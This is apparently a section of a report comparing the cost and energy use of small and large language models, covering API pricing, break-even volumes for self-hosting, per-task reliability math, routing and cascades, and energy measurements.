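Kimi and the two Gemma models have open weights, so anyone can download and host them. Kimi is a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and its price matches that of OpenAI's and Anthropic's mid-tier models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta call their cheapest models small but don't publish their sizes, so those models may not fit on one card.

Prices for the best models have both risen and fallen since 2023. According to the price site tokenpricing.pages.dev, GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens when it came out that year. In October 2025, Anthropic charged $15 and $75 for Claude Opus 4.1. gentic.news' *LLM API Pricing 2026* lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at $5 and $30 in April 2026, twice the price of its predecessor. The best models then cost $10 and $50 for a few months before the cut to $8 and $40. Output from the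 top model therefore costs only a third less than in 2023, although the model is far more capable.

Prices for the cheapest models rose before falling sharply. *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* (Willison, 2025) traces the price of Anthropic's small model from $0.25 and $1.25 for Claude 3 Haiku to $1 and $5 for Haiku 4.5. A year later, Haiku 5.5 cost a tenth of that. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Luna at $1 and $6 in June 2026, cut it to $0.20 and $1.20 in July, and priced its successor at $0.10 and $0.50 in September. OpenAI attributed the July cut to more efficient serving, but said serving costs had fallen by 20%, while Luna's price fell by 80%. Something else, perhaps a lower profit margin, must therefore explain most of the cut, and a company can't count on such a price lasting. Google, for instance, scheduled its Gemini 4 Argon to double in price on 1 December, and Morph's *Gemini API Pricing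 (November 2026)* (2026) lists two cheaper Gemini models that will double in price in January.

What customers pay also falls by less than the price per token. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, found that Haiku 5.5 splits the same text into about 1.25 times as many tokens as its predecessor. Its price also rises fivefold for prompts above 100,000 tokens. Anthropic expects the average cost of similar tasks to fall by about 75%, not 90%, according to a Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *价格暴降90%，多项测试超GPT-6 Luna！Anthropic最便宜模型来了*.

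Discounts can narrow the cost gap between large and small models. Anthropic halves its prices for work that can wait, and charges $0.20 per million tokens for any part of a Fable 5.2 prompt that is still in its cache. In the home-automation system of Kasnesis and colleagues, the longest prompts averaged 28,122 tokens. A prompt of that length would cost $0.22 at Fable's full input price, but about half a cent if all of it came from the cache. Low traffic also raises costs for renters, because the cache expires after five minutes, or after an hour for a higher initial charge.

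The usual comparison between a small specialised model and a large general one leaves out a third option, a small general model used through an API. This option requires no training data or hardware, and the customer pays nothing when idle. *Small Models Have Arrived* (French-Owen, 2026) describes having a model research a person's interests and build a personal news page. This cost about $1 each time with mid-priced models and about $0.10 with GPT-5.6 Luna, which gave results that French-Owen calls "pretty decent". That is one developer's impression, not a test of accuracy. If a small general model is accurate enough for a task, the specialised model's cost should be compared with $0.18 per 1,000 requests rather than $14.34.

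### The monthly volume at which owning pays

Owning replaces a charge per request with a monthly cost that is mostly fixed. The break-even volume is:

requests per month = fixed monthly cost / (API price per request − own extra cost per request)

As long as one card can handle all the traffic, an extra request costs almost nothing, so the second term in the bracket is close to zero. A card at $3 an hour costs $2,190 a month.

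Development adds to the fixed cost. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* lists the steps for replacing a large model in an agent: log its calls, remove personal data, group the calls into tasks, choose a small model for each task, fine-tune it, and repeat as usage changes. The computing is cheap. The paper puts fine-tuning at a few GPU-hours, at $3 each. Using Fable 5.2 to write the answers for 10,000 to 100,000 training examples of the size above would cost between $143 and $1,434. Most of the expense is staff time spent cleaning the data, building a test set, checking the results and keeping the server running.

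Suppose this takes an engineer two months at the start and a tenth of their time afterwards, and the company uses the model for two years. Willison cites median pay of $330,000 a year for software engineers at Uber in the United States. At that rate, the initial work costs $55,000, or $2,292 a month over two years, and the upkeep costs $2,750 a month. With the card, the total is $7,232 a month, and hardware accounts for less than a third of it.

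| Rented alternative | Break-even, card only | Break-even with development and upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | 153,000 requests a month | 504,000 |
| Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Sol | 611,000 | 2.0 million |
| Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna | 12.2 million | 40 million |

The specialised model breaks even with the most expensive models at one request every five seconds, a volume that many customer-service departments would reach. To break even with the small general models, it needs 15 requests every second, day and night. Patil's card, which can process up to 64 million requests a month, could handle that only if traffic were steady. If the busiest hour has three times the average traffic, the company needs four cards, and the break-even volume rises to 77 million requests a month.

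These volumes depend most on the assumed staff time. A company that already runs servers may need less staff time. It would also have to write and test prompts for a rented model, so only the difference between the two efforts belongs in the calculation. But anyone who leaves out hardware will overestimate the saving. Kasnesis and colleagues, who counted local computing as free, saved $1.77 over 43 requests. At that rate, a card at $3 an hour would pay for itself at about 1,750 requests a day, which is a lot for a home-automation system.

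### Published break-even studies

The published studies disagree mainly because they assume different levels of use. *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (2026) finds that one A100, rented for $3.07 an hour, can't compete with an API on price. The break-even volume is 3.7 billion tokens a month if the API charges $0.60 per million tokens, and 14.9 billion if it charges $0.15. The card produces only about 288 million a month at 70% utilisation. But that output implies a peak of about 157 tokens a second, roughly what a card delivers when it serves one request at a time. Patil's H100, a faster card with a full batch, produced 40 times that rate, or about 16 billion output tokens a month. With enough simultaneous requests, a single card could therefore reach both break-even volumes.

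*A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) calculates how many months it takes for a hardware purchase to pay off. Its monthly capacities correspond to running at full speed for 176 hours, or 22 eight-hour days. A $2,000 consumer card running Qwen3-30B yields 114 million tokens a month, while 16 A100s costing $240,000 yield 507 million from Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters. The smaller model therefore produces 27 times as many tokens per dollar of hardware. How quickly the consumer card pays for itself depends on which rented model it replaces. Its monthly tokens are worth $4,560 at Fable 5.2's output price, which recovers the purchase in two weeks, but only $57 at Luna's, which takes almost three years, excluding electricity and staff costs.

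*Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports the most favourable figures for self-hosting, with a running cost of $0.001 to $0.005 per million tokens, 40 to 230 times less than the cheapest APIs charged in January 2026. The price of the card is counted separately, in a break-even formula that assumes 30 million tokens a day and leaves out staff costs. When the model has to read retrieved documents of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, the running cost rises to between $0.03 and $0.14 per million tokens, and the break-even period becomes 5 to 30 times longer.

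Patil adjusts the comparison for actual traffic. At one request a second, Llama 3.1 8B saves only about a third against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which charges $12 per million output tokens. Assuming full utilisation would put the saving at 98%. However, Patil leaves out the API's charge for input. Each request has twice as many input tokens as output tokens, and including them at Gemini's price of $2 per million raises the saving to about half. Patil's comparison also predates the cheapest current models. Against Luna, with input included, the same card at Azure's price breaks even at about 11 requests a second.

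### The argument for centralised serving

Belcak and colleagues leave open the objection that centralised serving makes large models cheap. According to this objection, an endpoint for a specialised model is harder to keep busy than one for a general model, and a company that serves its own model has to pay for the set-up and for skilled staff.

A large provider can keep its hardware busier because random traffic varies less, relative to its average, as it grows. If requests arrive independently and 9 are in progress on average, the standard deviation is 3, the square root of 9. A server needs 18 places to handle three standard deviations above the average, so half of them are in use on average. A provider with an average of 900 requests in progress has a standard deviation of 30 and needs 990 places, of which 91% are in use on average. It can also combine customers in different time zones,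 whose busy hours don't coincide.

Belcak and colleagues reply that newer scheduling software, such as NVIDIA's Dynamo, lets operators divide a computing cluster flexibly among models, and that set-up costs are falling. Such software helps an operator who runs many models on a cluster, but does little for a company with one model on one card. Where it does help, it also benefits large general models.

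GPU rental prices rose in the second half of 2026. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) puts the H100 at $3.28 an hour in early September, up 22% in a month, and the newer B200 at $6.75. By late November the B200 cost $9.52 an hour, according to *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026), though the two B200 figures may come from different price series. The cloud company Nebius announced increases of 17% to 21% for four NVIDIA GPUs from 1 October, according to *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (Scott, 2026).

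정 attributes the September increase to a shortage of the newest accelerators, which sent buyers back to older ones. Memory chips were also scarce in 2026. Every accelerator has its own memory, so expensive memory should raise the price of new accelerators and, indirectly, the rent of old ones. It is unclear how much of the increase comes from memory. In the break-even example, a 20% higher rent adds $438 a month, or 6% of the total. Companies with their own models paid the higher rent in the same months that the price of Luna fell by more than 90%.

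The centralisation argument is strong against a single specialised model with little traffic, but it doesn't favour large models as such. It most strongly supports using a small general model through an API, since that model is also served centrally.

### Sharing a card among specialised models

A company with several narrow tasks can pool their traffic by using the same base model for all of them. The usual method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the base model's weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them, called an adapter, for each task. In Llama 3 8B, one attention matrix has 4,096 × 4,096 numbers, or about 17 million. LoRA represents the correction to it as the product of two thin matrices, 4,096 × 16 and 16 × 4,096, which together hold 131,000 numbers. An adapter that corrects two matrices in each of the 32 layers has 6.8 million parameters. At 16 bits it takes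 14 MB, against 16 GB for the base model, so a card has room for hundreds of adapters.

Requests for different tasks can then share a batch, and the GPU adds the correction from each request's own adapter. For 100 requests that each use a different adapter, it reads 1.4 GB on top of the 16 GB, or about 9% more. Ten tasks that each get one request a second can then run on one card instead of ten. By Patil's measurements, that lowers the cost from $7.60 per million output tokens to about $0.79, plus whatever the adapters add. This is a better answer to the point about idle endpoints than the reply about scheduling. However, every task must use the same base model, so a company can't pick a 1-billion-parameter model for an easy task and an 8-billion one for a hard task.

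A cloud provider can go further and put adapters from many customers on one base model, charging each customer by the token. OpenAI is leaving this kind of business, winding down its fine-tuning platform and closing it to new users. It still lists a fine-tuned version of o4-mini, an older small model, at $4 per million input tokens and $16 per million output tokens, which are 40 and 32 times Luna's prices.

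The other way to avoid paying for idle hours is to use an endpoint that scales to zero, which releases the GPU after some minutes without requests and starts again when the next one arrives. A job that runs for an hour each night then costs about $90 a month instead of $2,190. The first request waits while the provider finds a free machine, starts the software and copies the weights into the GPU's memory. At 2 GB a second, copying takes 8 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits and 70 seconds for a 70-billion-parameter one, so small models are better suited to scaling to zero. It works well when requests arrive together. With one request every few minutes, the company either pays for a GPU that rarely shuts down or makes many users wait for it to restart.

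## Cost per finished task

Cost per finished task is the money, energy or time spent on all attempts, divided by the number of attempts that succeed. The break-even volumes in the previous section count all requests, including those the model answered incorrectly. An agent may call its model dozens of times to complete one job, and a company also pays for the calls in failed jobs.

### The task length at which two models swap rank

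Suppose a task has L steps, a model gets each step right with probability r, and a single wrong step spoils the attempt. If errors are independent, an attempt succeeds with probability r^L, and one success takes 1 / r^L attempts on average. At a cost of c per step:

cost per finished task = c × L / r^L

Siraj and Barbati prove that this holds whatever the limit on retries. A limit lowers total spending and the number of finished tasks in the same proportion, so the cost per finished task stays the same.

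Now compare a cheap model with a more reliable one that costs more per step. Each extra step multiplies the cheap model's relative cost by the ratio of the two reliabilities, so its advantage shrinks steadily and runs out at:

swap length = ln(cost ratio) / ln(reliability ratio)

For reliabilities of 95% and 99% and a tenfold cost gap, this is ln(10) / ln(0.99 / 0.95) = 2.303 / 0.0412, or about 56 steps. The table gives costs as multiples of the cost of one step of the cheap model.

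| Steps | 95% model: attempts that succeed | Cost per finished task | 99% model: attempts that succeed | Cost per finished task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1.05 | 99% | 10.1 |
| 20 | 36% | 56 | 82% | 245 |
| 56 | 5.7% | 990 | 57% | 983 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 16,900 | 37% | 2,730 |

At 56 steps, the cheap model needs almost 18 attempts for each success. Few companies would tolerate so many failures, so many would stop using it well before tasks reached the length at which the other model becomes cheaper per finished task.

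The formula uses only the logarithm of the cost ratio. For Llama 3 8B and 70B, the calculated ratio of tokens per card ranged from 2.5 to 18, depending on the hardware arrangement. At these reliabilities, that range moves the point where the larger model becomes cheaper per finished task only from 22 steps to 70. The 80-fold price gap between the most expensive and cheapest hosted models moves it only to 106. Reliability has a much stronger effect. With the cost ratio back at ten, a cheap model that gets 98% of steps right remains cheaper per finished task for up to 227 steps, while one that gets 90% right does so for only 24.

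Energy, money and time each have their own swap length, because the two models differ by a different factor on each. Siraj and Barbati give a hypothetical pair of models with swap lengths of 17 steps for time, 64 for energy and 77 for money. The cheaper model is better on all three measures for tasks under 17 steps, and the more reliable one is better on all three above 77. For a 40-step task, the more reliable model is faster but the cheaper one uses less energy and money, so a company would have to decide whether speed matters more than the other two.

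The formula counts the full cost of every failed attempt. If the agent notices an error at once and starts again, failures cost less, and the point at which the reliable model becomes cheaper in the 95% and 99% example moves from 56 steps to about 81. Checking the work along the way lowers costs further. On a 60-step task, the cheap model costs 1,302 units per success and the reliable one 1,097. If a program can check the work after every ten steps and repeat only the faulty part, these costs fall to 100 and 663, excluding the cost of the checks. The cheap model is then much cheaper for a task of any length, because the comparison depends only on the number of steps between checks. Siraj and Barbati therefore advise designers to break long tasks into short parts that can be checked separately.

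A constant cost per step is also a simplification. Mane (2026) explains in *How to cut the cost of running AI agents* that an agent resends the system prompt, the tool definitions and the conversation so far at every step, so later steps cost more. Mane cites usage data from Vantage, a cost-tracking company, in which input tokens account for about 85% of a typical agent session's cost. If both models' costs grow at the same rate, the swap length stays the same. It is shorter if the less reliable model's costs grow faster, and longer if the more reliable model's costs do.

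### A pilot with 15 open models

Siraj and Barbati tested the formula on 15 open-weight models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, from Alibaba, Google, Meta, Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. All ran on one consumer graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX 5060 Ti with 16 GB of memory. The largest model fits on that card only when compressed to fewer than 5 bits per parameter. The pilot therefore compares small models with a compressed medium-sized one and leaves out the large general models that companies rent.

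The two tasks are synthetic conversations in which a program can check every reply. In the order task, the model keeps a running total of an order as items are added and removed. The sums are easy, and errors come from losing track of the order. In the tools task, a customer with five open orders asks for one change at a time, such as a refund or a new delivery city, and the model must reply with the one correct software command. About half of the requests refer back to earlier ones. The software returns only "ok", so the model has to keep track of the state of the account.

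Each model did 15 runs of 150 steps on each task. A task of length L counts as finished if the first L steps are all correct, so a single run gives a result for every length up to 150. The researchers measured the card's power 20 times a second and summed it over each call to get the energy used. The table shows five of the 15 models.

| Model | Order task: steps right | Kilojoules per finished task, 20 / 50 steps | Tools task: steps right | Kilojoules per finished task, 20 / 50 steps |
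|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 98.0% | 0.5 / 2.4 | 91.5% | 1.5 / none finished |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 98.8% | 0.4 / 1.8 | 93.0% | 3.7 / none finished |
| Ministral 3 8B | 99.7% | 2.1 / 6.4 | 97.0% | 1.8 / 12.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 99.8% | 1.3 / 4.0 | 94.8% | 3.0 / 48.4 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.95% | 4.2 / 11.0 | 98.8% | 4.2 / 12.2 |

On 20-step order tasks, Llama 3.2 3B used about a tenth as much energy per finished task as the 27-billion-parameter model. At 100 steps, Qwen3 1.7B used 39 kilojoules per finished task, almost four times as much as Qwen3 8B, which used 10.4 kilojoules. Much of that difference is due to the choice of small model. Llama 3.2 3B uses the same energy per step as Qwen3 1.7B but makes fewer mistakes, and at 100 steps it still used roughly the same energy per finished task as Qwen3 8B. The 27-billion-parameter model was not the most efficient at any length up to 150 steps.

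In the tools task, Llama 3.2 1B used the least energy for tasks of at most 4 steps. Qwen3 1.7B then used the least until about 20 steps, Ministral 3 3B until about 30, and Ministral 3 8B until about 50 to 60, when the largest model took over. Only six of the 15 models finished any 50-step task. The most reliable model made an error about once in 80 steps, compared with once in 2,000 in the order task. When all models make more errors, the absolute gaps in reliability between them widen, and larger models overtake smaller ones on energy use at shorter task lengths.

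Parameter count predicted both reliability and energy use poorly. Qwen3 14B was no more accurate than Qwen3 8B in the order task and used 68% more energy per step. In the tools task, Ministral 3 3B was more reliable than Qwen3 8B and used less energy. Qwen3 0.6B used about as much energy per step as the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Before considering task length, Siraj and Barbati could discard four models in the order task and five in the tools task because, for each one, another model was at least as good on reliability, energy and time.

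The test of the formula compared the swap length it predicts for each pair of remaining models with the length at which their measured energy curves crossed. The prediction fell within the 95% interval for 72 of the 88 observed crossovers. The median difference between predicted and observed lengths was 9 steps in the order task and 4 in the tools task. Eight of the 16 misses involved a model that had stopped succeeding at all before the predicted length. Another four involved two models of almost equal reliability, where a tiny error in the estimate changes the prediction a lot.

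This test is easier to pass than the count suggests, because many of the intervals are wide with only 15 runs. For Ministral 3 8B against the 27-billion-parameter model, the formula gives a crossing at 55 steps, the curves crossed at 49, and the interval runs from 23 to 88. The researchers also took the reliabilities from the same runs that they used to check the predictions, so the result shows only that the formula describes these data. They acknowledge this and plan a test on separate tasks.

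The theory also predicts that two models swap rank at most once for each resource. In 188 comparisons of energy or time, the curves crossed once in 129, never in 11 and more than once in 48. Most of the repeated crossings were either in the first few steps or between models within about 30% of each other, where the choice hardly matters.

Over 150 steps of conversation, energy per step rose as much as fourfold for the smallest models, but by no more than 25% for the largest. In 81 of the 100 model pairs compared on energy, the less reliable model's energy use grew faster. This fits the earlier calculation that small models save least on reading the cache, which grows with every step.

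Siraj and Barbati tested the fitted model by using it to choose a language model for each task length. The chosen language model's energy use was within 10% of the lowest at 136 of 150 lengths in the order task and 128 in the tools task. At the median length in the order task, always using the largest model took four times as much energy as the best choice. Always using the smallest took 3.5 times as much at the lengths it could finish, none of which exceeded 32 steps.

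The researchers list substantial limits: two synthetic kinds of task, one graphics card, 15 runs, no closed models, and energy readings that leave out the processor, main memory and cooling. Their basic formula also assumes that steps fail independently, that an agent never recovers from an error, that a second attempt is no better than the first, and that the number of steps in a task is known in advance. They cite work by Sinha and colleagues showing that errors become more likely while earlier mistakes remain in the context. In the pilot, several mid-sized models made errors later than a constant error rate implies. Adding up power call by call works only if calls don't overlap, so the figures describe a card without batching, and a busy server could have quite different energy ratios.

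### Actions that cannot be undone

Retries are possible only if a failed attempt does no harm. A payment or a booking cancellation has to be right the first time, so a model must be reliable enough for the task before its cost matters. If a company wants a 90% chance of success in a single attempt, a model that gets 95% of steps right can handle tasks of at most two steps, and one that gets 99% right can handle up to ten.

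In the pilot's order task, this rule allows about 9 steps for Llama 3.2 3B, 52 for Qwen3 8B, 112 for Gemma 3 12B and 230 for the 27-billion-parameter model. The last figure is an extrapolation, since the runs stopped at 150 steps. The largest model was never the most efficient when retries were free, but under this rule it is the only acceptable one for tasks of about 112 to 230 steps. In the tools task, no model is acceptable beyond about 9 steps. Siraj and Barbati conclude that the company should then change the task, for instance by having a person confirm each irreversible step.

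Labour also adds to the cost when a company's staff finish the tasks a model fails. In the 20-step example, the cheap model fails 64% of the time and the reliable one 18%. If finishing a failed task takes $5 of an employee's time, the reliable model saves $2.30 per task in labour. It is therefore cheaper overall unless its calls cost at least $2.30 more per task, even though the cheap model uses a quarter as much energy per success.

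### Expected cost per correct answer

Erol and colleagues (2025) apply the same ratio to single questions in *Cost-of-Pass*, dividing the cost of an attempt by the probability that it is correct. If a model never solves a problem, its cost for that problem is infinite. The researchers ran every model eight times on each of up to 128 problems per test set, and calculated the cost from the number of tokens and the providers' prices. The cheapest model by this measure depends on the kind of problem.

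Cost per correct answer strongly favours cheap models when the price gap is wide. In the price list that Erol and colleagues used, OpenAI's GPT-4o cost 16.7 times as much per token as GPT-4o mini. If both write answers of the same length and GPT-4o is right 90% of the time, the smaller model has the lower cost per correct answer as long as it is right more than 5.4% of the time; random guessing among four options would be right 25% of the time. The measure makes sense where a program can recognise correct answers and discard the rest, as with code that must pass a test. Where wrong answers can't be detected, they reach customers, and the measure leaves out the cost of those errors.

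Cost per finished task also depends on how much a model writes, independently of its size. On *TAU-bench Airline*, a Princeton leaderboard for agents that handle flight bookings, DeepSeek V3 finished 18% of tasks for a total of $10.73 in early 2025. DeepSeek R1, a model of the same size that reasons at length before answering, finished 10% for $30.18, or about five times as much per finished task. Current models succeed far more often, but any model that uses many more tokens without gaining accuracy still costs more per finished task.

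Panigrahy and Tyagi, whose work Siraj and Barbati summarise, compared energy use per goal achieved. Agent workflows used roughly four times as much energy as a single call, partly because of retries and partly because of planning and coordination. The agent used less energy where a tool call replaced a long stretch of generated text.

A company can also pay to make a cheap model more reliable. *Harnesses pay where models vary* (2026) describes an October experiment in which the software developer Naresh Jain had agents build a small web service ten times under each condition and graded the results with 178 hidden tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol passed every time at $0.41 per attempt. It still passed every time when Jain added detailed specifications and automatic checks, but the cost rose to $2.68. A cheaper model passed 3 times out of 10 without this help. With it, the model passed all 10 times,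 at a lower cost per accepted result than GPT-6 Sol working alone. Ten runs of one task can't show how general this is, but the added help is evidently worth paying for only when a model often fails without it.

### Handing hard cases to a larger model

A company need not choose one model for everything. In a cascade, the small model answers first, a check accepts or rejects the answer, and the large model redoes the rejected cases. If the small model costs s per request, the check v and the large model B, and a share p of requests is rejected, then:

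average cost per request = s + v + p × B

This is below B, the cost of always using the large model, if:

p < 1 − (s + v) / B

If the small model costs a tenth as much per request as the large one, and checking its answer costs a twentieth as much, the cascade saves money as long as it passes fewer than 85% of requests to the large model. If it passes on 30%, the average cost per request is 45% of the large model's.

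The check on a small model's answer can be a program that runs the answer, the small model's own confidence, or another model that grades the answer. Using the large model as the grader can cancel the saving from using a small one. In sorting mail, for example, most of the cost comes from reading the message, which the large model has to do whether it grades or answers. Published savings don't always account for the cost of grading. According to *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026), one method's reported saving of up to 60% appears to leave out the cost of the grading model.

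The same formula gives the average time per request, but requests the small model rejects take longer because they wait for both models. *Decision-Native Recommendation with Large Language Models* (2026) reports 38 milliseconds per recommendation for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and 140 for a 4-billion one. If the small model passes 30% of requests to the large one, the average is 80 milliseconds, but those 30% take 178. Once it passes on about 73%, the cascade is no faster on average than the large model alone. The combined times are sums of separate measurements and exclude the time spent on routing.

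The other risk is a wrong answer that the check accepts. Suppose a small model gets 900 of 1,000 requests right, and the check rejects 80 of the 100 wrong answers along with 45 of the right ones. The large model receives those 125 requests and gets 120 right. The cascade returns 25 wrong answers, 20 that the check accepted and five from the large model. If the large model alone would have made 20 mistakes on the same 1,000 requests, the cascade adds five.

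The most expensive general models cost $14.34 per 1,000 requests of the size used earlier. With the relative costs above, this cascade costs $3.94, saving $10.40, or $2.08 for each of the five extra mistakes. If a mistake costs the company more than that, in a support call or a refund, the cascade loses money. Tokens are so cheap compared with staff time that a small difference in errors can outweigh a large saving on models.

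Some routing systems set a maximum error rate and then look for the cheapest way to meet it. *CopRoute* (2026) describes a test in which the strongest single model missed 18.6% of general-knowledge questions, well above the chosen limits. The policies designed to meet those limits all cost more than that model because they could call several models for one question. Routing can therefore also be used to improve accuracy at a higher cost.

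### Tests of cascades and routers

Unlike a cascade, a router chooses a model before either one has answered. This avoids paying for both models on hard questions, but the router must estimate difficulty from the question alone.

FrugalGPT, which Chen, Zaharia and Zou published in 2023, was the first cascade for commercial APIs. It trains a small classifier to score each answer and tunes the order of the models and the score at which the cascade stops. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* gives its main result as a saving of up to 98% at the accuracy of the best single model. On a set of news headlines, FrugalGPT matched GPT-4 at a fifth of the cost. Both figures depend on 2023 prices and on the gap at the time between GPT-4 and cheaper models. RouteLLM, a router of the same generation by Ong and colleagues, predicts whether a question needs the stronger model.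 It learns to do this from data on which of two answers people preferred.

*A Multi-Criteria Decision Framework for Enterprise LLM Routing* (Nowak, 2026) tested a router on 500 synthetic prompts covering ten company departments. GPT-5 nano scored each prompt on seven criteria, including business risk, required accuracy and sensitivity to cost. A formula using weights from three managers then chose between GPT-4o mini and GPT-5, except that high-risk prompts always went to GPT-5. Three AI judges, each with different instructions, decided by majority vote whether an answer was usable without substantial changes.

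| Strategy | Usable answers | Total cost | Cost per usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always GPT-4o mini | 434 of 500 | $0.08 | $0.0002 |
| Router | 472 | $1.29 | $0.0027 |
| Always GPT-5 | 473 | $2.06 | $0.0044 |

The router cost 37% less than always using GPT-5 and produced one fewer usable answer. Always using the small model, however, cost about a fourteenth as much per finished task as the router. This measure again leaves out what happens to the 66 unusable answers. The router produced 38 more usable answers than the small model alone for an extra $1.21, or about 3 cents each, far less than paying an employee to rewrite them.

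The router sent 190 prompts to GPT-5, although GPT-4o mini had failed on only 66. A cascade with a perfect, free check would have sent only those 66 to GPT-5 and cost about $0.36 in total, assuming GPT-5's average cost per prompt. The router cost $1.29. The difference is the potential saving lost by choosing a model before seeing GPT-4o mini's answer, although no such check exists for business prose.

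Several details limit what a company can take from the result. The veto relied on a risk level that Nowak assigned when creating the prompts, and real messages have no such label. Removing both the veto and a small margin in favour of the cheaper model lowered the share of usable answers from 94.4% to 92.6%. A simple rule based on risky words and categories reached 93.4%, not significantly worse than the full router. On the 170 high-risk prompts, the router cost more than always using GPT-5, because it sent nearly all of them to GPT-5 and the scoring added to the cost. The router's average response time was longer than that of either model alone. The judges agreed only moderately, and no person checked their verdicts.

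Other tests confirm that difficulty is hard to judge in advance. LiteLLM, which makes routing software, ran three models on 300 prompts for its *Auto Routing Benchmark* and found that a rule-based complexity score did not predict when the cheapest model would give an acceptable answer. The middle model cost 14.1 times as much as the cheapest and did worse, so choosing the right models mattered as much as routing between them. *Routing Beyond Task Categories* (2026) reports only small gains from routing on biology questions when all methods had the same budget.

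Falling prices also reduce how much a router can save. In *Scout Before You Route* (2026), a small model predicts from the question whether each larger model will succeed and how much text it will produce. Running the small model adds a noticeable cost when the larger models are priced at well under a dollar per thousand questions, as the cheapest hosted models now are.

*Delegent* (Lin, 2026) describes another way to divide the work, an agent system in which a large model stays in charge of the whole task and gives a small one limited jobs, such as running tests or searching documents. With a 27-billion-parameter helper, spending on the large model fell by 67% on long coding tasks and 59% on search, with no loss in performance. With a 2-billion-parameter helper, it fell by 66% on coding. Since the helper's size made so little difference, the saving probably comes mostly from giving the large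 model less material to reread at each step. The percentages cover only the large model's bill, and Lin assumes that the company already owns hardware for the helper.

Handing the rest of a job to a cheaper model partway through would have worked much less well for Workloft, a small company. In *The handoff that saved 3%, not 30%*, Alfred and Bob (2026) replayed the logs of 20 agent jobs and calculated the cost of switching to a cheaper model once the planning seemed complete, and switching back at any sign of difficulty, such as an error or a newly discovered file. This would have saved 2.5% to 3.6%. Never switching back would have saved 43% to 62%, but 38% of the steps after the switch showed a sign of difficulty. The cheaper models never ran these steps, so they might have managed many of them. In these jobs, at least, hard steps kept appearing until the end, which favours delegating single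 pieces of work over handing over everything that remains.

*Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (Nambiar, December 2026) reports the largest recent saving. Nambiar adapted the instructions for a banking benchmark to each model's failures and, in one configuration, also sent difficult situations to a larger model. Much of the saving may therefore come from better instructions rather than routing. The 7% covers the whole cost of inference, and Nambiar measured success at three budget levels on tasks not used for tuning.

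The figure leaves out developer time. The method also needs a way to tell successful runs from failed ones, which a benchmark provides but a bank would have to build. At the engineer's pay assumed in the break-even example, a month of this work costs $27,500. If tuning cuts the cost of a task from $1 on the large model to 7 cents, the company recovers that month's pay after about 30,000 tasks. If a task costs 10 cents on the large model and tuning cuts that by the same percentage, it takes about 300,000.

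## Measurements of energy per query

Prices are a poor guide to energy use because a provider can change its profit margin, and formulas for energy per token need measurements to calibrate them. Several groups have directly measured how much energy models use to answer queries, but they less often check that the models they compare are equally good. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (Masthan Ali, Danish and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 123 studies of energy-saving techniques and found that researchers inconsistently evaluate the trade-offs between energy, latency and accuracy.

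### Fine-tuned classifiers and early general models

In *Power Hungry Processing*, Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell (2024) made the first systematic comparison of the energy that task-specific and general models use in operation. They measured 88 models on ten tasks involving text or images. For each task, they took eight of the most downloaded models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran 1,000 queries from each of three datasets, repeating this ten times. They also tested eight general models, with 222 million to 11 billion parameters, on three of the text tasks, using written instructions. They ran every query on an A100 GPU without batching.

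The paper gives most of its comparisons in grams of carbon dioxide per 1,000 queries. All the experiments ran in one data-centre region, so the ratios are the same for energy.

| Task | Task-specific model | General model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying the sentiment of a text | Fine-tuned BERT: 0.32 g | Flan-T5-XL, 2.8 billion parameters: 2.66 g | 8 |
| Classifying the sentiment of a text | Fine-tuned BERT: 0.32 g | BLOOMz-7B, 7 billion parameters: 4.67 g | 15 |
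| Finding the answer to a question in a passage | Fine-tuned BERT-large: 0.70 g | Flan-T5-base, 222 million parameters: 2.36 g | 3.4 |
| Summarising | 4–10 g | 20–30 g | 2–7.5 |

Model size explains only part of these gaps. The largest BLOOMz model has over 12 times as many parameters as the smallest but used only about twice as much energy (104 watt-hours per 1,000 queries, compared with 54). In the question-answering task, the general model Flan-T5-base used 3.4 times as much energy as BERT-large, even though it has fewer parameters.

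Much of the gap therefore arose because only the general models generate their answers as text. Luccioni and colleagues point out that a model has to score every entry in its vocabulary to generate a word, while a sentiment classifier scores two categories. The software that runs text generation may also use a fixed amount of energy per query, which would be a large share of the total when queries run one at a time. The length of the text can't explain the gap, because the general models wrote only about one token when classifying and a few when answering questions. In summarisation, where both kinds of model generate text, the gap was smaller, and the researchers attribute most of that gap to model size. None of the task-specific summarisers had more than 600 million parameters.

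Model size affects energy use more when a model is too large for one GPU. An earlier study measured about 4 watt-hours per query for BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters. That is 40 times the energy BLOOMz-7B used, though BLOOM has only 25 times as many parameters. However, the BLOOM figure comes from a live service and includes the energy used to keep it running.

Luccioni and colleagues didn't match the models on accuracy. They tested all of them with standard software to make sure that their performance was comparable, but chose the task-specific models by popularity. The accuracy of the text classifiers varied widely, and the general models were more accurate on average. The results show how much energy a classifier can save, but a company would still have to find or train one that is accurate enough.

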